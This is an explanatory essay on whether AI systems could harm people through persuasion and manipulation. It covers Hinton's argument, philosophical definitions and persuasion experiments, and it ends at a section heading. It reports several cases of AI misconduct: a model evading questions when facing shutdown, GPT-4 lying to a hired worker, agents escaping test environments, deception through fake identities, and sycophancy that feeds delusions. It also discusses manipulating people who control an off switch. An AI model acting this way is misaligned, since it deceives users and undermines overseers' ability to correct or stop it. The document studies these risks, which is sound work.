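# Harm through words alone: the argument that AI systems could persuade people into harmful actions, and the evidence

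## What it means for a machine to do harm through words

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce only text. They cannot fire a gun or carry cash out of a bank, but they can cause harm through readers who act on that text. A person who trusts a false message may send money to a thief, stop taking a medicine or attack somebody. How serious the risk is depends on whether AI can persuade people, whether it tries to, and whether people then do harm. Evidence on one of these points is of surprisingly little use in judging the others.

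### From predicting text to pursuing a task

The systems at issue are language models, which developers train to predict text. During pre-training, a developer feeds the model a very large amount of human writing and adjusts its internal settings whenever it wrongly predicts what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions.

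Developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant mostly by using human ratings. People compare several answers to the same question and mark the ones they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to the technique, explains that the developer uses these comparisons to train a separate program, a reward model, which gives any piece of text a single score for quality. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable settings) in this way, and human judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

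The ratings measure whether people like an answer. Answers people like are usually useful and true, but not always, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on such ratings may reward a model for manipulating its users.

A plain chatbot only answers whoever writes to it, but an AI agent can look somebody up and write to them first. Developers make an agent by giving a language model software that lets it plan, remember and use tools such as email or a web browser, and then setting it a task to pursue over many steps.

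### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion

The most useful definitions come from researchers at Google DeepMind. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets them out, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on them.

Persuasion covers any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them, so long as they could in principle resist. A man who wants to borrow his sister's car persuades her if he phones and asks nicely until she agrees. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons that she can examine, as when he shows her from the timetable that no bus reaches the hospital where he has an appointment. Manipulation bypasses or weakens her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or an emotion.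 He might make her feel guilty by reminding her of everything he gave up for her when they were young. Deception, which the DeepMind researchers treat as a form of manipulation, means deliberately causing a false belief. He would be deceiving her if he said he had a hospital appointment when he was going fishing. Coercion moves her by a threat or by removing her options, as when he says he will tell her employer about her drinking unless she hands over the keys.

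Coercion is not persuasion under this scheme, but blackmail, a form of coercion, requires only words, so it still belongs to the subject. El-Sayed and colleagues set coercion aside in 2024 as largely hypothetical for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed blackmail among the things an agent could do to a target.

Real conversations mix these categories. A fitness coach, in an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Language models also confabulate, meaning they produce plausible statements that are false, so a user may reason correctly from a claim the model made up. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes such merely apparent reasons from real ones. Nobody set out to deceive this user, but the DeepMind definition of manipulation includes "misrepresenting information".

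### Why manipulation is wrong, if it is

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is and why it is wrong. Some manipulation seems to be done openly, which counts against the popular view that manipulation is hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, yet most people would call persistent nagging manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a digital health assistant that openly tells a user to be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. Klenk prefers a test of indifference, under which a manipulator does not care whether the influence shows the target any good reason to go along. This test fits software fairly well because it does not require a plan to manipulate.

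If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it causes, a doctor who manipulates a patient into a treatment that works would have done nothing objectionable, and few philosophers accept that. Many say instead that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to run their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to support her autonomy, though an honest method would still have been better. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that manipulated people do make their own choices, and that courtship would hardly survive without some manipulation.

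Claudia Mills argues that manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a thing and uses reasons as levers. Robert Noggle argues that it is wrong because of the mistakes it induces. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself and holds that wrongful cases always infringe some other right. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that her counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people already dispute whether these tactics are moral.

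A moderate position is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed, as when an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

If harm is all that matters, a chatbot that flatters its users has done nothing wrong until someone is harmed, but if autonomy matters, the conversation itself already wrongs them. The DeepMind researchers keep both ideas by separating process harm, the wrong of manipulating someone at all, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the influence works. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm but may not lead to outcome harm. A machine could also do damage through words without manipulating anyone, because rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who accepts good arguments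 for giving a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

### Where the harmful aim comes from

Often the aim behind the harmful words comes from a human operator. A fraudster uses a model to write personalized scam messages, or, in one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an autocrat retrains a model to answer questions about the government with misleading statistics. The operator can also be the developer, as in their example of a romantic companion app that persuades a user that nobody else cares for them as much, to keep them talking. In these cases the model is a tool, and the operator is to blame, as with any other tool.

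The aim can also arise from a goal that the system itself is pursuing. The fastest way for an agent to finish a task may be to get a person to act, and the agent may use a lie or a threat to do so, although nobody asked for either. Saying that a system has a goal does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggests checking whether the person's behaviour served the agent's objective function, the quantity that the agent works to increase. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concluded that researchers could not rule out systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

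In practice, the line between a model's actions and its human operator's is blurry. In one test reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages implying that it faced shutdown. The model settled on being vague in its written reasoning and gave an evasive reply. The evasion came from the model, although the researchers had given it the goal.

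In other cases, nobody has a harmful aim. A model that learned from human approval tends to agree with its users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy, and it may go along with whatever a user says. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusions. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and one told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These conversations had already gone wrong, so the figure does not represent ordinary use.

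In theory, a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a user who isn't gullible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, and even this user could spiral into a false belief. Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not remove the danger, because a one-sided selection of them can still mislead. Warning the user about sycophancy reduced the danger but did not remove it. This shows that such spirals are possible, but does not measure how often they happen to real people.

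Whether flattery without intent counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Some philosophers require intent, some allow a looser sense of the word for machines, and others blame a designer who took too little care. These views differ on who is responsible for the damage to the user, but the damage is the same on all of them.

### Who gets hurt

The victim may be the person in the conversation, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's mistaken treatment plan and never sees a doctor.

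The person harmed may instead be a third party. El-Sayed and colleagues list harms that include a user coming to hate a group and using physical force against it, and a user giving away other people's personal information. In these cases the user is an instrument, someone who acts on a system's word in a way that serves the system's goal or output rather than their own considered interest. An instrument can also be a victim, because a manipulated attacker has suffered process harm even though someone else suffers the worst outcome. This is a reason to prefer El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 account of outcome harm to the one in Akbulut and colleagues, which covers only harm to the person whose belief or behaviour changed and so excludes a stranger who gets hurt.

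The harm may also fall on many people at once, through large-scale scams or a slow loss of public trust in sources of information. Even rare effects can harm many people when a system is widely used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 700 million people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, every week. If one in 100,000 of them came away with a dangerous belief (an illustrative rate), that would be 7,000 people a week. The same report finds little systematic evidence so far that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory.

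### How to read the measurements

Experimenters measure propensity, which is how often a system attempts to influence people in a given way, and efficacy, which is how often the attempt succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm, counting the share of a model's responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises or invented urgency. They use efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm, measuring it by comparing people who talked to the model with people who did not. They call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. In their experiments, the frequency of attempts did not consistently predict success.

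Studies usually report results in percentage points or as odds ratios. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 20% of people sign a petition unaided and 33% sign after talking to a chatbot, the increase is 13 percentage points, or about two-thirds more signers. Researchers also use points for shifts on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. An average shift of 12 points on that scale may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It does not mean that 12% of people changed sides or would act on their views.

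An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. Odds are the share of people for whom an event happens divided by the share for whom it does not. If 20% sign unaided, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2 doubles that to 0.5, which is one signer for every two people who refuse, so about 33% sign. In general, if *p* is the unaided share and *R* the odds ratio, the new share is *Rp* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*).

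The same ratio can therefore stand for very different changes, depending on where people start:

| Share who sign unaided | Odds unaided | Odds after doubling | Share who then sign | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

An odds ratio of 1 means the event was equally likely in both groups, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely with the AI. Researchers normally report a range of uncertainty around the ratio, and if that range includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

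What the comparison group does also matters. In the DeepMind experiments, that group read cards that argued for one side. A ratio of 1 there means that the model moved people no more than the cards did, and the cards may have moved them quite a lot.

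## The argument that words are enough, and Hinton's version of it

The idea that a talking machine could be dangerous predates machines that talk well. It began with the question of whether people who built an AI cleverer than themselves, and did not trust it, could confine it to a computer with no outside connections and only ask it questions.

### Before Hinton

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, bet two people that he could play a confined AI in a text-only chat and talk them into releasing it, and he won both bets.

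Ten years later Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a study of such a machine, which they called an Oracle AI because it only answered questions. As *Alignment of Language Agents* summarizes the set-up, the Oracle sits in a single computer that its keepers can reset, can read background information but not change it, and is at least as intelligent as a person. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be dangerous. One danger was that a clever enough Oracle might manipulate its gatekeepers into connecting it to machinery. Locks and resets don't prevent this, because an Oracle is only useful if somebody reads its answers.

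Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among the abilities that could let an AI far more capable than people overpower them. Besides talking its way out of confinement, such an AI could recruit human supporters and steer governments.

While these earlier arguments concerned hypothetical machines, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and five colleagues at DeepMind, considered existing systems such as GPT-3. Safety researchers at the time mostly had robots and other machines that take actions in mind, and a 2016 survey of accident risks had argued that systems which only speak or recommend could do relatively little harm. Kenton and colleagues disagreed. They worried less about a confined AI tricking its way out than about a designer's mistake in the training data or reward producing a model that deceives or manipulates. They also conceded that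 limiting a system to text makes it less powerful and probably easier to control.

### What Hinton said

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, worked for five decades on neural networks, the learning systems behind today's language models, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. Within days of announcing in May 2023 that he was leaving Google, he gave the best-known version of the argument.

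On 2 May Hinton told CNN that an AI much smarter than people would be "very good at manipulation because it will have learned that from us", as Korn reported in *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* (2023). The next day he spoke by video at an MIT Technology Review conference, and *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (2023) records what was said. The interviewer said that when a chatbot made him uneasy, he just closed his laptop. Hinton answered that these systems would have learned manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. He compared their target to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realize they could refuse both. Even if machines couldn't pull levers themselves, he said, they could "certainly get us to pull levers".

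That week he also asked Pedro Domingos on Twitter how he planned to make sure that a much smarter machine didn't manipulate people into giving it control. Domingos, a computer scientist, had written that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilization was baloney.

In October 2023, Scott Pelley of the CBS programme 60 Minutes asked Hinton what was wrong with simply turning off a malevolent system. Hinton replied, "They will be able to manipulate people, right?" (CBS News transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023).

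Hinton sharpened the claim in 2025. In a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said that a superintelligent AI could wipe people out "just by talking to us". He compared this with Donald Trump, who in Hinton's view had invaded the US Capitol without going there. Egan's CNN article *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* (2025) paraphrases his warning at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that AI might one day control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. In another interview he predicted that AI would become better than people at manipulating emotions. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes his explanation that AI had learned to manipulate "just from trying to predict the next word".

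Hinton kept repeating the nursery comparison in 2026, but his warnings that year were increasingly about hacking, an ability that leaves an AI with less need to persuade people. In August, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other systems, he said that people could not expect to keep control by outthinking AI, Egan reported in *Godfather of AI* (2026). In September he told CNN that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). In an interview that the Hungarian outlet 444 covered in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), he expected leaders to take the danger seriously only after something like a worldwide blackout or a hack that stopped payments for a week.

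Hinton never set the words-only argument out formally. Pieced together from his remarks, it has four premises:

1. A model that learns to predict human writing learns how people influence one another.
2. A more capable speaker does this better than people do, and without their noticing.
3. A system with goals finds human help useful in reaching them.
4. People carry out physical acts on the strength of words.

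### What a text predictor learns about people

Much human writing records one person trying to influence another. Knowing which appeals people make, and to whom, helps a model predict how a begging letter continues or what a jealous husband in a novel says next. The text often includes the reply too, so the model is trained on the appeal and the response together. Hinton goes further and says that predicting the next word really accurately requires understanding the sentence.

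Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, rejects that. In a reply to a talk that Hinton gave in New York in 2026, which Lichtenberg describes in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026), Marcus called language models "interactive fiction" that developers train to predict the language of actual beings. He may be right, but the premise that words are enough would still hold, because a letter from a fictitious widow can persuade someone to send money whether or not its author understands grief.

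A better reason for doubt is that writing records many more attempts at influence than results. In a novel, the author decides whether a seduction works, and published sales scripts seldom include the number of people who hung up. A model trained on such writing may learn what people *think* is persuasive, which psychologists and advertisers would both say is often wrong. Feedback from real conversations could correct these mistakes, but the usual feedback is users' ratings, which mainly reward a model for pleasing them.

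Hinton proposes choosing AI training data more carefully. He asked the New York audience whether they would teach a child to read using the diaries of serial killers. Developers could easily exclude such diaries, but removing all manipulation would also remove most novels, along with the passages from which a model learns to recognize a con and warn someone about it.

### Better than people, and unnoticed

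Hinton's two comparisons with children describe different kinds of manipulation. A parent who offers a child peas or cauliflower limits the options, and the child thinks it has made a free choice. A chatbot might do the same to an adult by asking which of two investments to buy when the sensible answer is neither. A child bribed with candy knows exactly what it is getting but cannot weigh the candy against what it gives up. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine might help them notice when their options have been limited, but it would do little to help them resist a bribe.

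Both comparisons rely on the gap between a superintelligent machine and an adult being like the gap between an adult and a toddler, but the two differ in some ways. Unlike a toddler, an adult knows that people lie, and can phone a sister for advice, look the offer up or sleep on it. Very clever people also often fail to persuade their own relatives, and past some point extra intelligence may not help a speaker at all, because the obstacle is what the listener already wants and believes.

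The best support for the premise is a point Hinton made about medicine. He told the MIT Technology Review conference that a doctor who has seen 100 million patients would notice patterns that are invisible to one who has seen a thousand. Software can gather that much experience because 10,000 copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool what they have learned. The same reasoning, applied to a salesman instead of a doctor, is a serious argument for superhuman persuasion.

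Another of Hinton's reasons for expecting rapid progress applies poorly to persuasion. In closed systems such as mathematics, he said in New York, an AI can invent its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures, much as the program AlphaGo did once it generated its own games of Go. Persuasion is not a closed system, because someone has to test the messages on people, or on simulated people who may be unrealistic in ways the model cannot detect, and then wait to see what they do.

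Hinton also said, in a 2023 television interview, PBS's *The future of AI*, that AI might manipulate people into giving it more power and "we might not have a clue what's going on". If he is right, neither a lack of complaints nor people's confidence that they made up their own minds would rule out manipulation. The claim is still testable, because researchers can measure how well AI persuades people without relying on those people to notice it. By 2025 Hinton was saying that AI was already about as persuasive as a person, and more persuasive if both could see the target's Facebook page. Controlled experiments can check this claim because it is about existing systems.

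### Why a system would seek human help

Hinton gives the example of a system told to get from Britain to North America, which will work out for itself that it needs to get to an airport. That is a subgoal, and some subgoals, which researchers call convergent instrumental goals, are useful for almost any purpose. Gaining control is one, since it makes other things easier, and staying switched on is another, since a system can't finish a task while it is off. At Ai4, Hinton predicted that any smart AI agent would quickly develop both.

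A system that produces only text can act outside the conversation only through people. If it also had a web browser and a bank login, it could do some things itself, and would need a person mainly for tasks that software can't do, such as signing a form, carrying a parcel or approving a change that its operators have reserved for humans.

The usefulness of human help does not by itself give an AI system a reason to manipulate anyone, because asking is easier and people often help when asked. Lying is useful when an honest request would fail, usually because the person would object to what the help is for. In a test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on GPT-4, the model got help from a hired worker after telling the worker that it had a vision impairment. The risk from this premise therefore depends a good deal on whether people would refuse to serve the system's goals if they knew them.

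It is less clear whether present systems have goals in any full sense. Kenton and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for an AI to be *trying* to do something, and that asking the AI would not settle the matter because nobody could rely on its answer. They suggested treating the system as if it were pursuing an objective and checking whether that predicts its behaviour. KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'* reproduces remarks from 2023 in which Hinton was sure that the systems would be skilled at manipulation but unsure whether they would use the skill for ends of their own. The evidence has changed since then. Egan reported that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that an Anthropic model had used fake identities to deceive real people without being prompted to.

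### From a sentence to an act

The premise that words lead to physical acts is the least controversial of the four. Armies and warehouses both depend on people carrying out instructions. Hinton could have chosen a clearer example than the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, because people still dispute how far Trump's words caused it.

Even on Hinton's reading, the comparison overstates a chatbot's power to persuade. Trump was the sitting president, speaking to a crowd that had travelled to Washington for the occasion after weeks of hearing that the election had been stolen. A chatbot talking to a stranger has none of these advantages. But unlike Trump, it can spend hours with each listener in private and answer every doubt as it comes up.

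Hinton also told One Decision that AI was probably involved in the attack, through software that targeted messages at people based on their Facebook pages. He offered no evidence for this. If it did happen, human campaigners used the software to choose an audience, but the software did not do the persuading.

The Capitol attack does illustrate how a speaker who persuades almost no one can still cause a great deal of damage if the audience is large enough. About 74 million Americans had voted for Trump two months earlier, and roughly two thousand people entered the building, or about one for every 37,000 Trump voters.

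### How many conversations it takes

Suppose a model's words persuade 1 listener in 1,000 to do something harmful that they would not otherwise have done. If 3,000 people listen and decide independently, the probability that they all refuse is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So there is about a 95% chance that at least one complies, and on average three do.

If *p* is the chance that one listener complies and *n* is the number of conversations, the chance of at least one compliance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, it takes roughly 3/*p* conversations to reach a 95% chance.

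| Share of listeners who comply | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

An AI could be more dangerous than a person without being more persuasive, because it can talk to far more people. No human con artist could hold three million conversations, but that many would involve less than half of 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

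Nobody has measured the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the true rate must differ greatly between clicking on a link and hurting somebody. The independence assumption is also strong, and the answer changes a lot without it.

The chance of at least one compliance can be much lower if all the listeners hear the same script. Suppose half of all scripts persuade 1 person in 500 and the other half persuade nobody. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but if an operator picks one script at random and uses it 3,000 times, the chance of at least one compliance drops from 95% to about 50%, and more conversations cannot raise it above 50%. Copies of a single model are likely to share weaknesses in the same way.

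Listeners can also warn others. Suppose that 1 listener in 100 reports the attempt, and that a single report is enough for the company running the model to shut the campaign down. A report is then ten times as likely as compliance in any given conversation, so the chance that anyone complies before the shutdown is 1 in 11, or about 9%, however many conversations the operator had planned. The chance would be much higher if hardly anyone reported, which is why Hinton's claim that people would not notice matters to the argument.

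Some acts need more than one person. If any ten people will do, 3,000 conversations have only about a 0.1% chance of finding them, but some 16,000 have a 95% chance. That is only about five times as many as it takes to find one person, although somebody would still have to get the ten to act together. An act that needs two *particular* people, such as the two holders of a pair of keys, is much harder to bring about. If each gives in with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and neither influences the other, the chance that both do is one in a million. Trying the same people again does not help much, because somebody who has refused fifty times is less likely than average to give in.

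Hinton's off switch is a case of this kind. Only a few people would control it, so a machine trying to stop them could not rely on reaching many people and would have to be extraordinarily persuasive. Scams and incitement to violence, by contrast, can work with any victim or attacker, so reaching many people can make up for a lack of skill.

### Would people act against their own interest?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Self-interest matters here because people with a lot to lose have reason to stop and check. A person loses nothing by telling an experimenter that they have changed their mind about a tax, but may lose a great deal by handing over their savings or the password to a company's servers.

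Much of the danger could remain even if the prediction is right. The victim of an investment fraud believes the fraudster's false facts and invests out of self-interest, so there is no resistance to overcome. A person who harms somebody else may not be acting against their own interest either. Romance scammers and cult recruiters do get people to ruin themselves, so software that only matched trained humans would still be dangerous, especially if it cost a few cents per conversation.

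The prediction is more damaging to the comparison with toddlers. If the best AI is only about as good as the best human at getting people to do things that require a real sacrifice, then the people who control an off switch can resist it about as well as they would resist a skilled con artist, and with some training they should do fairly well. To find out who is right, researchers need experiments in which participants lose something real by giving in and trained human persuaders attempt the same task as the AI. Studies of opinion change don't settle the question, however large the effects.

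### Systems without lasting goals

The simplest chatbots start every conversation from scratch, so they cannot carry a plan from one user to the next or run a long campaign to persuade anyone. Marcus's objection is stronger here than it was against the premise about learning, because if a model is only producing the next line of a fiction, it may have no goals.

But a short-lived goal can still do damage. An AI agent that spends an afternoon on a task has a goal for that afternoon, and persuading a clerk may take ten minutes. Hinton worried in 2023 that somebody would give these systems the ability to create their own subgoals, and he pointed out that a version of ChatGPT already called on ChatGPT. After the escapes in the summer of 2026, Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", told CNN that the agents were amoral, not evil,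 and were just trying to complete their goals. Some harms, such as those from fraud and flattery, don't require the system to have a goal of its own.

The objection still counts heavily against the larger conclusion that AI systems could take power by talking. That would mean directing thousands of conversations towards one goal over months or years, and something would have to keep that goal fixed. Many copies of a model that each mislead their own user may do a lot of harm without sharing a plan.

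### Institutions and protective AI

People have always talked each other into things, and institutions have defences against it. Banks call customers back on a known number, some decisions require two signatures, and some contracts allow a cooling-off period. Each of these means that a single conversation is not enough. Requiring two signatures protects less than it would if the signers decided independently, because colleagues trust each other and the second signature is sometimes a formality.

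Other AI systems could help too, by screening messages for scams or giving people a second opinion before they act. Hinton places his hopes in a similar idea, and told One Decision that the people with the most resources would have to build benevolent AIs to keep the malicious ones under control. Since 2025 he has argued for giving AI "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In Toronto in 2026 he said that only AIs that care in this way will protect people from rogue AIs, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He admits that he does not know how to build them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who also spoke at Ai4, thinks this is the wrong way to frame the problem and wants AI that preserves people's dignity and their power to act for themselves.

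At the same conference a year later, Hinton gave a reason to doubt defences in general. Talking about hacking, he said that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. Persuasion is somewhat easier to defend against, because every failed attempt leaves someone who could report it. It is harder in another respect, because loneliness and greed can't be patched like flaws in software. Protective AI also brings back the original difficulty, since the people it protects have to take its word about whom to trust.

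### Huang's complaint about the forecasts

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a New York Times podcast in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He also said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity was "not grounded on science" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

Huang has a point about the number, which doesn't come from any model or data set and varies. Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20% over thirty years, and in July 2025 he put the chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In Toronto he "optimistically" put the risk of extinction below 15%. Hinton replied to Huang that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of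 crashing. The bus comparison explains why a 10% risk would matter but gives no reason to think the risk is 10%.

But the argument about words does not depend on that number. Researchers can test whether people do what a machine tells them, and whether models lie to get help, without forecasting extinction. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, and Hinton has said that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in denying that it will go rogue. That is a reason to check Huang's claims, though it doesn't make them wrong.

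Hinton's first warnings, in 2023, had met similar complaints. An Associated Press report that Fortune carried on the day of his MIT Technology Review talk quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Gomez, whose company Cohere has Hinton as an investor, said that such fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning", and gave the example of models somehow getting access to nuclear weapons. It takes no such leap to imagine a model talking a pensioner out of her savings. The same report quotes Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who accused Hinton of skipping over the harms that AI was already doing, such as spreading hate speech, to worry about more distant ones. Her criticism applies much more to the takeover scenario than to frauds and delusions, which also harm people now.

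## Experiments on whether AI can change minds

To measure persuasion, researchers ask participants to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to talk to an AI that argues for the policy or to join a control group. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings, usually adjusted for the first ratings. Some researchers ask for another rating weeks or months later.

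Without a control group, researchers could mistake ordinary drift for persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. In the stronger experiments, the control group also chats with an AI, but about something unrelated to politics, so chatting with an AI cannot by itself explain the result. Some people may still give the answer they think the researchers hope for. Asking again months later helps with that, since few people would keep doing this for so long.

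### A contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans for all four in advance, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a person or one of six language models, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes.

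The researchers recruited 132 ordinary members of the public, but they also sought stronger opponents. They recruited 87 of the best performers from a three-week tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone argued about, and the researchers paid each of them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and earned £140 an hour. Each group except the ordinary members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000.

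| Persuaders | Average shift against the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Even the best human persuader in the first two experiments moved people by only an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI.

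Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the humans catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters came back with longer messages and 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their scores rose by only 1.0 point, which may be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table's 4.6 pools three experiments.)

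### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the experiment that included coaching, the researchers also held some of the AI systems to human length and speed, at about 55 words and 92 seconds per message. Their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a range of uncertainty from −1.7 to +1.6. Shorter conversations don't explain the drop, because people had as many exchanges with the slowed AI as before.

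The researchers think the extra speed matters because it lets the AI supply more information. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far people's views moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no longer a clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

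An earlier and larger set of experiments supported the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that campaigners admire did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking people about their experiences and listening to the answers.

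*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Of the participants who had leaned towards believing the theory, 16.5% leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% when the researchers barred the AI from using evidence or reasoned counterargument. Chatbots that used no evidence also persuaded fewer people in a 2025 study of voters, according to Scientific American's report, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

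This explanation can fit a result from *Just the Facts* that seems to contradict it. Instructing the AI to be brief halved its words and cut its claims by about a third, with no clear loss of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so the effect of cutting claims depends on the proportion cut. Going from 37 claims to 12 lowered persuasion by about 4.2 points. On the same curve, losing a third of the claims would lower it by 4.2 × ln(1.5) / ln(37/12), or about 1.5 points, which is easy to miss in an experiment of that kind.

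The evidence that the number of claims matters is even weaker than the evidence for speed and length. The cap on the AI changed all three at once. More claims might persuade people for several reasons. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Debaters know this last effect as the Gish gallop, after a creationist who made more points than his opponents had time to answer. If this effect explains much of the AI's lead, then some of what looks like rational persuasion works by overloading people's reasoning, which is close to what the DeepMind researchers call manipulation.

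### The cost to accuracy
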